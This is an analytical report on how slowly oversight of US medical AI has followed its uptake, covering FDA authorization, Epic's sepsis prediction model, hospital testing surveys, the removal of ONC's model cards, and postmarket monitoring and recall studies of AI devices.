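If Wu's database holds about 40% of claims, the 15,097 eye tests it recorded imply roughly 38,000 nationally between January 2021 and June 2023. About 38 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors generally advise them to have their eyes examined every year or two. If every claim was for a different person, the software had reached about one in a thousand of them. This estimate is crude, because the database leans toward commercially insured people under 65 and some clinics may run the test without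 billing for it. But even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only about 1%, five years after authorization.

### Whether uptake is the slow step

These figures support an argument that oversight of medical AI is not slow. The FDA reviews a device before anyone may sell it, typically within months. The manufacturer then waits about three years for a payment route, and doctors adopt the product gradually after that, if at all. In mid-2024, according to trade reporting that IntuitionLabs quotes, Medicare had assigned payment to only about ten of the more than 900 AI devices then listed. If other uses of AI followed this pattern, regulators would have years between judging a system and seeing it in wide use.

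Mammography software gives this view some support, because few clinics used it before Medicare paid for it. But the newer devices spread slowly even after they had payment codes, so payment can't be the whole explanation. Price, refused claims and the work of fitting a new test into a clinic's routine probably matter too. The eye test's spread depends on primary care clinics that have never photographed retinas, whereas radiologists could add detection software to mammograms they were already reading.

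The main objection to the argument is that most medical AI never appears in claims, because hospitals don't bill for it separately. For example, after the separate fee for mammography software ended in 2017, a mammogram bill looked the same whether or not a clinic had used the software. An analyst searching 2018 claims would have found no trace of the software, although most American clinics were using it. Wu and colleagues excluded mammography software from their study because older, traditional detection software dominated the codes.

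Viz.ai's stroke alert is also missing from the counts, because Medicare paid for it through the hospital's inpatient bill and all four studies searched for procedure codes. The counts therefore don't measure how many stroke centers use it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also miss AI inside imaging hardware and AI that hospitals install locally or run through their electronic records.

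The authorizations suggest that much AI use doesn't appear in claims. According to IntuitionLabs, four companies that sell scanners, GE HealthCare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Canon, together hold 304 authorizations for radiology AI, about a quarter of the radiology total. Much of their AI probably comes as part of a scanner or a software upgrade, for example to sharpen an image or outline an organ. A hospital that buys a new scanner may start using several authorized AI tools the same day without submitting any AI claims.

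Despite this objection, claims are probably a fair guide to the use of tools that have codes, because a clinic that runs the HeartFlow analysis or the eye test has a good reason to bill for it. But these tools are a biased sample. Companies seek a code when their product performs a new service that a doctor can charge for. When a product saves staff time or comes bundled with equipment, the hospital can justify it from its own budget and nobody needs to create a code. Slow uptake is therefore well supported for tools with codes but unproven for those without, where surveys of hospitals are a better source than claims.

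Tools that don't need a regulator's authorization can spread even faster. In 2023, about two thirds of hospitals reported using predictive AI, much of it built into their electronic records, while commercial insurers paid for a few thousand AI services among 16 million patients.

It is also doubtful that authorization is the oversight that matters. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched a clinical trial registry and the medical literature for FDA-authorized AI devices, up to December 2025. Only 34 of 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start. Twelve had posted results, and three had evaluations of outcomes that patients would notice, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. A search like this will miss some trials, such as those registered under an earlier product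 name, but it would have to miss a great many to change the overall result.

Requiring outcome trials may be unreasonable for software that outlines an organ on a scan, where a check against expert drawings could be enough. The lack of trials is more serious for software that changes a diagnosis or a treatment. If oversight means an independent evaluation of whether patients benefit, nearly all of these devices have yet to receive it, and oversight has trailed even their slow uptake. Mammography software was also approved first, and good evidence came long after it was in majority use. Recalls and monitoring after sale are further checks, but they also come after the FDA's decision.

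In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from parts of the 510(k) requirement. Had the agency agreed, some products that now need a review before sale would have gone on the market without one. The FDA refused in a letter dated April 1, 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026), the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, adds that the agency did not accept an earlier clearance as proof that a company could develop its next product competently. In September 2026 the FDA published another notice about exempting these kinds of software, so the April letter may not have settled the matter.

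## Hospital risk-prediction models and the rules that followed them, 2015 to 2026

Harrison.ai had to petition the FDA because its radiology software needs a review before sale. Software that predicts which hospital patients will get worse often gets no such review, because Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016.

### What Congress exempted in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act became law on December 13, 2016. Section 3060(a) removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, and the FDA cannot demand a review of a product that is not a device. The exemption covers programs that give clinicians information or advice about a patient, on four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews:

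- The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test device or a monitor.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

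The first condition keeps mammography software under FDA review, but a model that uses laboratory results and blood pressures already in the record can meet it more easily. The fourth is harder for a risk score to meet, because a nurse who sees a score of 8 out of 100 may have no practical way to check how the model calculated it. Congress was in effect relying on clinicians as the safeguard, which works only if they have the time and information to disagree with the model.

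The FDA then had to explain how it interpreted the conditions. It published draft guidance in December 2017, a second draft in September 2019 and the final version in September 2022. For almost six years after the Act, vendors largely judged for themselves whether their products were exempt.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. In 2018, Epic Systems, the largest vendor of electronic health records, released a model to give such a warning, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

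The first version of Epic's sepsis model was a penalized logistic regression, trained on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. It multiplied each item in the patient's record, such as a temperature or a laboratory result, by a weight and converted the total into a risk. "Penalized" means that training keeps the weights small so that the model does not follow quirks in its training data. The software gave every emergency and hospitalized patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose a threshold, and a score at or above it could trigger an alert.

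One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because someone had noticed the problem. Such a prediction improves a model's measured accuracy without helping the patient.

In June 2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published an external validation by a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong. An external validation is a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer had not used. The team examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and counted a score of 6 or more as an alert. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalizations, about 7%.

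The model flagged 843 of those 2,552 cases before sepsis began and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, including more than 6,000 without sepsis, and only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients whom doctors have not yet treated, but the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

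The burden on staff depends on how a hospital sets up its alerts. With one alert per patient, clinicians at Michigan would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, cites the Michigan study's figure of about 109 alerts per true case if every high score had produced an alert.

The team measured overall accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

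The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. The same review pooled three external studies with 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance, so one hospital's result is a poor guide to another's. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments in Texas and found its sensitivity too low to be useful.

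### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan team had taken a hypothetical approach, without the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before turning the alerts on. The objection is fair for the missed cases and the alert counts, which change with the threshold. It is a much weaker defense of the model's accuracy, because the AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so changing the threshold cannot improve it. Refitting the model to local patients might have improved the AUROC, and Epic built that option into the next version.

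The second version came out in 2022 and uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. In a 2026 study, Wong and a larger group that included Michigan researchers tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had first refitted the model to its own patients. The researchers set each health system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

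| Health system | Threshold score needed | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But the new model's threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases, and it could have found this out only by testing the model on its own data.

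Staff would still face many false alarms, because clinicians would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) offers one reason a model can have a high AUROC and still produce so many false alerts. The second version's AUROC was 0.86 when judged once per hospitalization but only 0.62 when judged on each separate prediction, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse deciding whether to respond to an alert needs the per-prediction figure, because the per-hospitalization figure measures how well the model ranks patients over a whole stay.

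Epic also advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong's group therefore excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study included no hospitals that used the model without refitting it, so results at such hospitals may be worse.

None of this shows whether the alerts save lives, and there is some evidence in their favor. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth, published in 2022, emergency patients received antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of a different system, TREWS, covering 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. But response speed was not randomized, and wards that respond quickly may also be better at treating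 sepsis.

Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organizations were still using the first, three years after Epic had replaced it. The United States has roughly 4,400 non-federal acute care hospitals, judging by the size and response rates of the federal hospital surveys, so about a sixth of them were using the second version. If the organizations using the first version were similar in size, about a third of hospitals used one version or the other. Epic's release date for the first version is known, but no public source shows when hospitals adopted it.

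### The FDA's guidance on decision support

The FDA's final guidance, issued on September 28, 2022, read the exemption narrowly. It placed risk scores for a specific disease and advice on urgent decisions outside the exemption. Its examples of regulated devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. Epic's model was a device under this reading, which came four years after the model's release, and hundreds of hospitals continued to use such a model without FDA authorization. They could do so partly because, as Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* notes, such guidance is not binding.

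Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The statute's text gives them some support, since none of its four conditions mentions urgency or risk scores. The FDA's better argument rests on the fourth condition, because a clinician with minutes to act on a sepsis alert cannot do much independent review, even if the software displays the reasons for the alert.

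The FDA replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026. The agency had taken almost six years to settle its first interpretation of the exemption and kept it for a little over three. Under the new guidance, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for certain prediction software, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. The law firm Cooley described the updates as incremental, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, considered them more than minor and found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency aimed to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI.

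### How many hospitals test their models

No regulator checks these models before use, which leaves the checking to hospitals. The federal health IT office (ONC, called ASTP for a period) asked about hospitals' checks in the same surveys that found 66% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. These shares are broad because they also include use of older statistical tools such as APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive care patients.

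Two analyses of the 2023 survey appear to contradict each other on how many hospitals tested their predictive models. In January 2025, according to MedTech Dive, a team led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias. Later that year ONC put the figures at 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. Both analyses cover the same 1,696 hospitals and share an author.

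The difference comes from what counts as testing. The survey asked hospitals what share of their models had been evaluated using data from the hospital or its health system: all, most, some, few, none or don't know. ONC's higher figures include every hospital that had tested at least a few of its models. Its figures for hospitals that had tested all or most are 63% and 44%, almost the same as those in *Health Affairs*. The remaining two-point gap in the accuracy figures probably reflects how the analysts handled missing answers.

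| Check on local data | 2023: at least a few models | 2023: all or most models | 2024: at least a few models | 2024: all or most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after the model goes live | not asked | not asked | 79% | 58% |

The coverage gap for bias testing in 2023 was therefore 27% on the loose definition and 56% on the strict one. Nong's team wrote that the 56% were not systematically protecting patients from biased AI. This is right if "systematically" is stressed, since about half of those hospitals had tested some or a few of their models. The strict figure is more informative for patients, because the loose definition counts a hospital that has tested two of its twenty models the same as one that has tested them all.

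In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know about bias. Excluding these and the hospitals that had tested at least a few models leaves only about 3% that reported no accuracy testing and 5% that reported no bias testing. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who ought to know, so most of the "don't know" answers should probably be counted in the coverage gap.

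Even the strict figures may be too favorable. Hospitals reported their own behavior, and MedTech Dive notes that concern about biased algorithms may have led some to overstate what they did. Only 58% of hospitals responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024. The survey also had no questions about how thorough a test was, or whether anyone changed a threshold or switched off a model because of it.

Independent hospitals test their predictive models the least. The table gives the 2024 figures. Its last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and have checked all or most of their models.

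| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tested accuracy | Tested bias | Monitored after going live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Records from the leading vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Records from another vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

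The gap between independent hospitals and those in multi-hospital systems is growing. From 2023 to 2024, the share that had tested most of their models for accuracy fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals and rose from 66% to 76% among those in systems. Nong's explanation, in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, is that well-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and have the staff to evaluate them. Hospitals with fewer resources buy models off the shelf, which developers may have designed for quite different patients.

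But the hospitals that test these models least also use them least. Among independent hospitals, 37% use predictive AI, and 59% of those have not tested most of it for accuracy, which comes to about 22% of all independent hospitals. The equivalent share of hospitals in larger systems is about 21%. Roughly 26% of independent hospitals and 33% of those in systems use predictive AI without having tested most of it for bias. A policy aimed only at small hospitals would thus miss most of the problem, because hospitals in systems are far more numerous and generally larger.

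### The transparency rule and its removal

ONC can influence predictive tools through its certification program for electronic records. The program is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In December 2023 ONC finalized a rule, HTI-1, that added requirements for predictive tools. The rule took effect on March 11, 2024 (ONC, *HTI-1 Final Rule*), and its decision-support requirements began on January 1, 2025 (ONC, *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet*, 2023).

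Since then, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, which people in the industry call a "model card". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a site about AI in health care, these include who built and paid for the tool, the patients it is meant for, its training data, its validation and known limits, and the plan for monitoring it. Vendors must also apply risk management to these tools. The rule sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply while selling a model as weak as Epic's first version, as long as it disclosed the results.

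ONC proposed to drop these requirements in December 2025, less than a year after they began. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, and one of the revisions would have ended the model cards. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still ends the model cards. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on October 28 and takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's notice to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*.

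Nonalgorithmic summarizes the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

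Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the main readers had always been the committees that decide which tools a hospital buys and keeps, not clinicians at the bedside. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, which supports this reply. The survey also found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records vendor, the kind of company that certification covers. The argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility is also weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because in January the FDA chose not to enforce its requirements for some of these products.

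There is little evidence on whether the cards changed anything. Surveys found that hospitals tested more of their models in 2024 than in 2023, but both surveys came before the requirements began, so the 2025 survey is the first that could show an effect. A hospital can still demand the same information in its contract with a vendor. Large systems have the bargaining power to do that, but an independent hospital that tests few of its models will often have no figures from the vendor and few from its own tests.

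### Dating the checks

Hospitals answered the 2023 survey between March and August, so most were using predictive AI by August of that year at the latest. Use grew by five percentage points from 2023 to 2024. At that rate, it would have reached 50% in about mid-2020. The true date may be somewhat later, because technologies usually spread fastest around the halfway point, or earlier, because the survey counts older scores such as APACHE IV. A reasonable working estimate is mid-2020 to mid-2023.

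| Oversight event | Date | Time since Epic released its sepsis model in 2018 | Lag from majority use of predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large external validation of Epic's model | June 2021 | about 3 years | not comparable (one product) |
| Final FDA guidance | September 2022 | about 4 years | between −1 and 2 years |
| Transparency requirements in force | January 2025 | about 6½ years | between 1½ and 4½ years |
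| Federal duty on hospitals to test accuracy locally | none by December 2026 | at least 8 years | at least 3½ years |

The last row is an open case, and accreditors have so far offered hospitals only voluntary guidance on local testing.

Independent researchers produced a large study of Epic's sepsis model, which the FDA had not reviewed, about three years after its release. Mammography software, which the FDA had approved, went nearly nine years without such a study, so FDA review evidently did not bring outside evidence sooner. One likely reason the sepsis study came sooner is that the Michigan team could find the scores and the patients' outcomes in the same electronic records, while mammography researchers had to link readings from dozens of clinics to cancer registries and wait a year to learn which cancers radiologists had missed.

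The transparency requirements are harder to enter in a table of lags because they end on December 28, 2026, just under two years after they took effect. A table that listed only start dates would show predictive AI as a case in which oversight arrived, without showing that the requirements had ended.

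## Monitoring of AI devices after sale and professional guidance, 2019 to 2026

Once the model cards end on December 28, 2026, hospitals will have less information about the risk models that the FDA does not review. They know somewhat more about authorized devices, because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind each one. But that evidence was gathered before the device was sold, and a device that was accurate in 2021 may be less accurate in 2026 even if its software has not changed.

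### Why accuracy can fall after sale

Most authorized AI devices are locked, meaning the software gives the same output for the same input until the manufacturer updates it. Their accuracy can still change, because it also depends on the patients and the hospital. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists shifts in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and health care infrastructure as causes of what is known as data drift, concept drift or model drift. A hospital may buy new scanners whose images differ from those used to train the software. Doctors may start treating a disease earlier, so that a laboratory value that used to precede a crisis no longer does. Staff may come to rely on the software more than they did when the hospital first tested it.

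In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of Epic's sepsis model because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and set off spurious alerts. A slow decline in a model's performance is much harder to spot than an abrupt, widely known change like this one.

Monitoring AI software for drift requires someone to count errors against a baseline, preferably across many hospitals. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women a year, 50 of them have breast cancer, and its radiologists find 44 of the 50 with the help of detection software. If the software deteriorates and they find only 39, five more women a year go home with a missed cancer. No machine has broken, and each case looks like the misses that happen in any clinic. Even if the clinic counted its misses, the rise from six to eleven could be bad luck, because chance alone moves the number by two or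 three in a typical year. If 20 such clinics pooled their results, misses would rise from 120 to 220, which chance could not plausibly explain.

### What adverse-event reports catch

The FDA's older system relies on reports of individual incidents. Manufacturers must tell the agency when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. This system suits faults that people can see, such as an infusion pump that stops or an implant that cracks. The international coding scheme for such reports has 27 broad categories of device problem. Many are physical, such as material integrity, temperature and contamination, while one covers software and another covers incorrect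 output.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the database for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Only 52, about 6%, had a matching report. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 14 of those had a report. When the team also counted safety notices on regulators' websites in 18 European countries, 21 of the recalled devices had some public warning sign and 22 had none.

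Searching by product name probably missed some reports, and a device with few users will have few reports. Even so, the manufacturers of about half the recalled devices seem to have learned of the fault in some other way, perhaps from their own testing or from complaints that never became public reports.

Hospitals' internal incident systems have a similar weakness. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that AI can produce outputs that look plausible but are clinically inappropriate, and that existing safety systems may not capture such errors without adjustment. In August 2026 ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, extended its reporting network to AI tools and asked clinicians to report any incident where AI might have contributed to an error. By November it had begun to receive reports, though these still depend on clinicians noticing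 the errors.

### The FDA's steps since 2019

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate changes to AI software. A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorized device normally needs a new authorization, which is awkward for software that a company might retrain every few months. The FDA addressed this with the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer includes in its original application. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

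The FDA next released an action plan on January 12, 2021, according to the American College of Radiology's notice *FDA Releases AI ML Action Plan*. The plan listed five intended actions, including publishing draft guidance on change plans and running pilot projects to monitor performance in real use. AuntMinnie's *FDA publishes action plan for medical AI software* reported that the agency meant to publish the draft guidance in 2021. It came out on April 3, 2023, a few months after Congress wrote change plans into law.

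The final version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is dated December 4, 2024. The agency reissued it on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. FDA's current web page for the guidance gives only the August 2025 date, so readers who rely on it will date the final guidance eight months late.

| Date | FDA step | Legal force |
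|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Discussion paper on changes to AI software | None |
| January 2021 | Action plan | None |
| December 2024, reissued August 2025 | Final guidance on change plans | Recommendations only, though an authorized plan limits what that manufacturer may change |
| January 2025 | Draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime | None, and still a draft in October 2026 |
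| September 2025 | Request for comment on measuring performance in use | None |
| August 2026 | Discussion paper on generative AI devices | None |
| November 2026 | ECRI discloses a contract to develop a way of evaluating devices in use | None for manufacturers |

None of these steps requires a manufacturer to measure how well its device works in hospitals. A change plan makes it easier for a company to fix a model whose performance has declined, but a company can have such a plan without ever checking for a decline.

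Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can require a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already on sale. This power covers only certain groups of devices, such as those whose failure could seriously harm patients and those that stay in the body for more than a year. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, reports that the FDA has described this authority as limited and has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance significantly. Coleman favors concentrating on devices whose outputs have given objective grounds for concern. That would cost much less than monitoring every device, but it requires a warning sign, and most of the devices in Ren's study had none.

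Mammography software reached majority use in mid-2005, so the lag before a general duty on manufacturers to track accuracy in use is at least 21 years. R2's post-approval study does not count as a general duty because it covered only one product.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Newberger, *Request for Comments*, 2025). It asked which metrics hospitals and companies track, where their data come from, and what triggers a closer look. It said the request was neither draft nor final guidance and proposed no change in policy. The agency was still collecting basic information more than four years after listing monitoring pilots in its action plan.

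One defense of this pace is that the FDA had no established monitoring method to require. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 reviews of how hospitals and developers oversee clinical AI after building it. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but they contained little evidence from systems in routine care and no agreed thresholds for acting on a decline in performance. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because many of them may draw on the same earlier papers, and El Arab's team did not measure this overlap. The defense is partly fair, but a regulator can help create a method by requiring manufacturers to try some, and the FDA itself proposed pilots in 2021.

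The agency has done more since then, though slowly. Its scientists are researching how to detect changes in a device's inputs and monitor its outputs. In October 2026 it listed the lifecycle guidance, a draft since January 2025, among the documents it most wants to finish in the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). The contract with ECRI is the most practical step so far. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help build the framework, but he gave no timetable or contract value (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI issued its own announcement on December 3.

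### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls give a rough measure of how often devices fail after sale. A recall can mean withdrawing a device or correcting it, for example with a software update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, counting each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate recall. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109, and delays or loss of function for 44. When the study ended, 108 were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

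Manufacturers began 79 of the recalls, or 43%, within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Some of this is unavoidable because the products are new, and a device that the FDA cleared in 2023 could not yet have had a recall in its third year. Lee's team also ran a survival analysis, which allows for devices' different ages, and estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two after that. Recalls therefore do cluster early, although the comparison with older kinds of device is less certain.

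Early recalls also suggest many of the faults were present when the FDA cleared the devices. Drift would usually take longer to appear and might never lead to a recall. Better testing before sale could catch the early faults, but it would do little about drift that starts years later.

Both Lee's team and Ren's examined whether devices without clinical evidence were more likely to have a recall.

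| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Data up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls within 12 months | Median of 458 days from authorization to recall |
| Recall risk without clinical evidence, after adjustment | 2.8 times the odds (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | 1.39 times the hazard (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

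Lee's result concerns devices with no reported validation, while the figure from Ren's team concerns devices with missing information about clinical studies. Before adjustment, Ren's numbers were similar to Lee's. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices that lacked a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Most of that difference disappeared after Ren's team adjusted for other device characteristics, and the remaining estimate is compatible with no effect. The team still reported an association because it required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

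A link between missing evidence and recalls is plausible, but neither study shows that a clinical trial would have prevented the recalls. Products that combine software with a physical device made up about a quarter of Ren's sample but 29 of the 43 recalled devices. Recall statistics may therefore be of little use for judging standalone software, which is what most people have in mind when they worry about medical AI.

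Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee's team suggested that investors may push such companies to launch devices too quickly. Alternatively, these companies may sell to more hospitals and have more staff handling complaints, so someone is more likely to find a fault. A manufacturer has to detect a problem before it can recall a device, so a device with no recalls may be reliable or may have nobody checking it.

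### What manufacturers disclose

To check a device for drift, a hospital needs to know how well the device performed originally, on which patients, and how the manufacturer plans to monitor it. The FDA's public summaries are the obvious place to look. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, August 2026) screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles: fairness between groups of patients, validation across sites, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Traceability, the principle closest to monitoring, includes logs, records of where the data and model came from, and continuing evaluation.

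Salih's team reports that 24.7% of 519 summaries had no evidence on any of the six principles. This understates the problem, because the team had already dropped 586 summaries for containing no relevant evidence. With those included, 714 of 1,105 summaries, or 65%, disclosed nothing on any principle. Evidence on traceability appeared in 43 summaries (8% of the 519 and 4% of the 1,105), and no summary covered all six principles.

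Disclosure did not improve overall between 2021 and 2025. Among the 519 summaries, the share with evidence on fairness rose from 13% to 34%, but the share with evidence on usability fell from 36% to 16%. An earlier review of 692 devices, which Salih's team cites, found that the racial or ethnic makeup of the patients in the validation data was reported for only 3.6% of devices.

These studies measure what manufacturers published. A company may have given the FDA much more in confidence, as Salih's team acknowledges, so a thin summary does not prove that a device is poor. The FDA also never asked manufacturers to meet the six principles, which come from FUTURE-AI, a voluntary international guideline whose lead author, Karim Lekadir, co-wrote the study. But hospitals can't see what companies tell the FDA in confidence. Schabacker has compared the disclosure he wants from suppliers to a nutrition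 label, which is close to what ONC's model cards provided.

### Advice from professional bodies

Radiologists, who use most of the authorized devices, were early to write guidance. In October 2019 North American and European radiology societies issued a joint statement on the ethics of AI. In January 2024 five societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published practical advice on buying AI tools and monitoring them after installation. In June 2024 the American College of Radiology began to recognize imaging centers that, among other things, keep an inventory of their AI tools, have a governance group and monitor performance. The college has also set up a registry that pools results from different sites, which allows comparisons a single clinic can't make.

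Other professional groups wrote broader documents. The American Medical Association adopted its first policy on AI in 2018 and a longer set of principles in November 2023, covering oversight, transparency and doctors' liability. The American Heart Association published an advisory on evaluating and monitoring AI in November 2025. All of this guidance is voluntary, but lawyers may cite it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital would have done.

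The Joint Commission has leverage over hospitals because it accredits most of them in the United States, and Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the program's conditions. If it made monitoring of AI an accreditation standard, the effect would be nearly that of a federal rule. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidance's main elements as risk-based management, multidisciplinary teams, transparency with patients and continuous monitoring.

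The guidance is voluntary, and hospitals do not need to follow it to keep their accreditation. The two organizations planned to add detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification. Hospitals could show the certification to patients and insurers, but the hospitals most likely to apply already monitor their tools. The certification would probably do little for the independent hospitals that test least.

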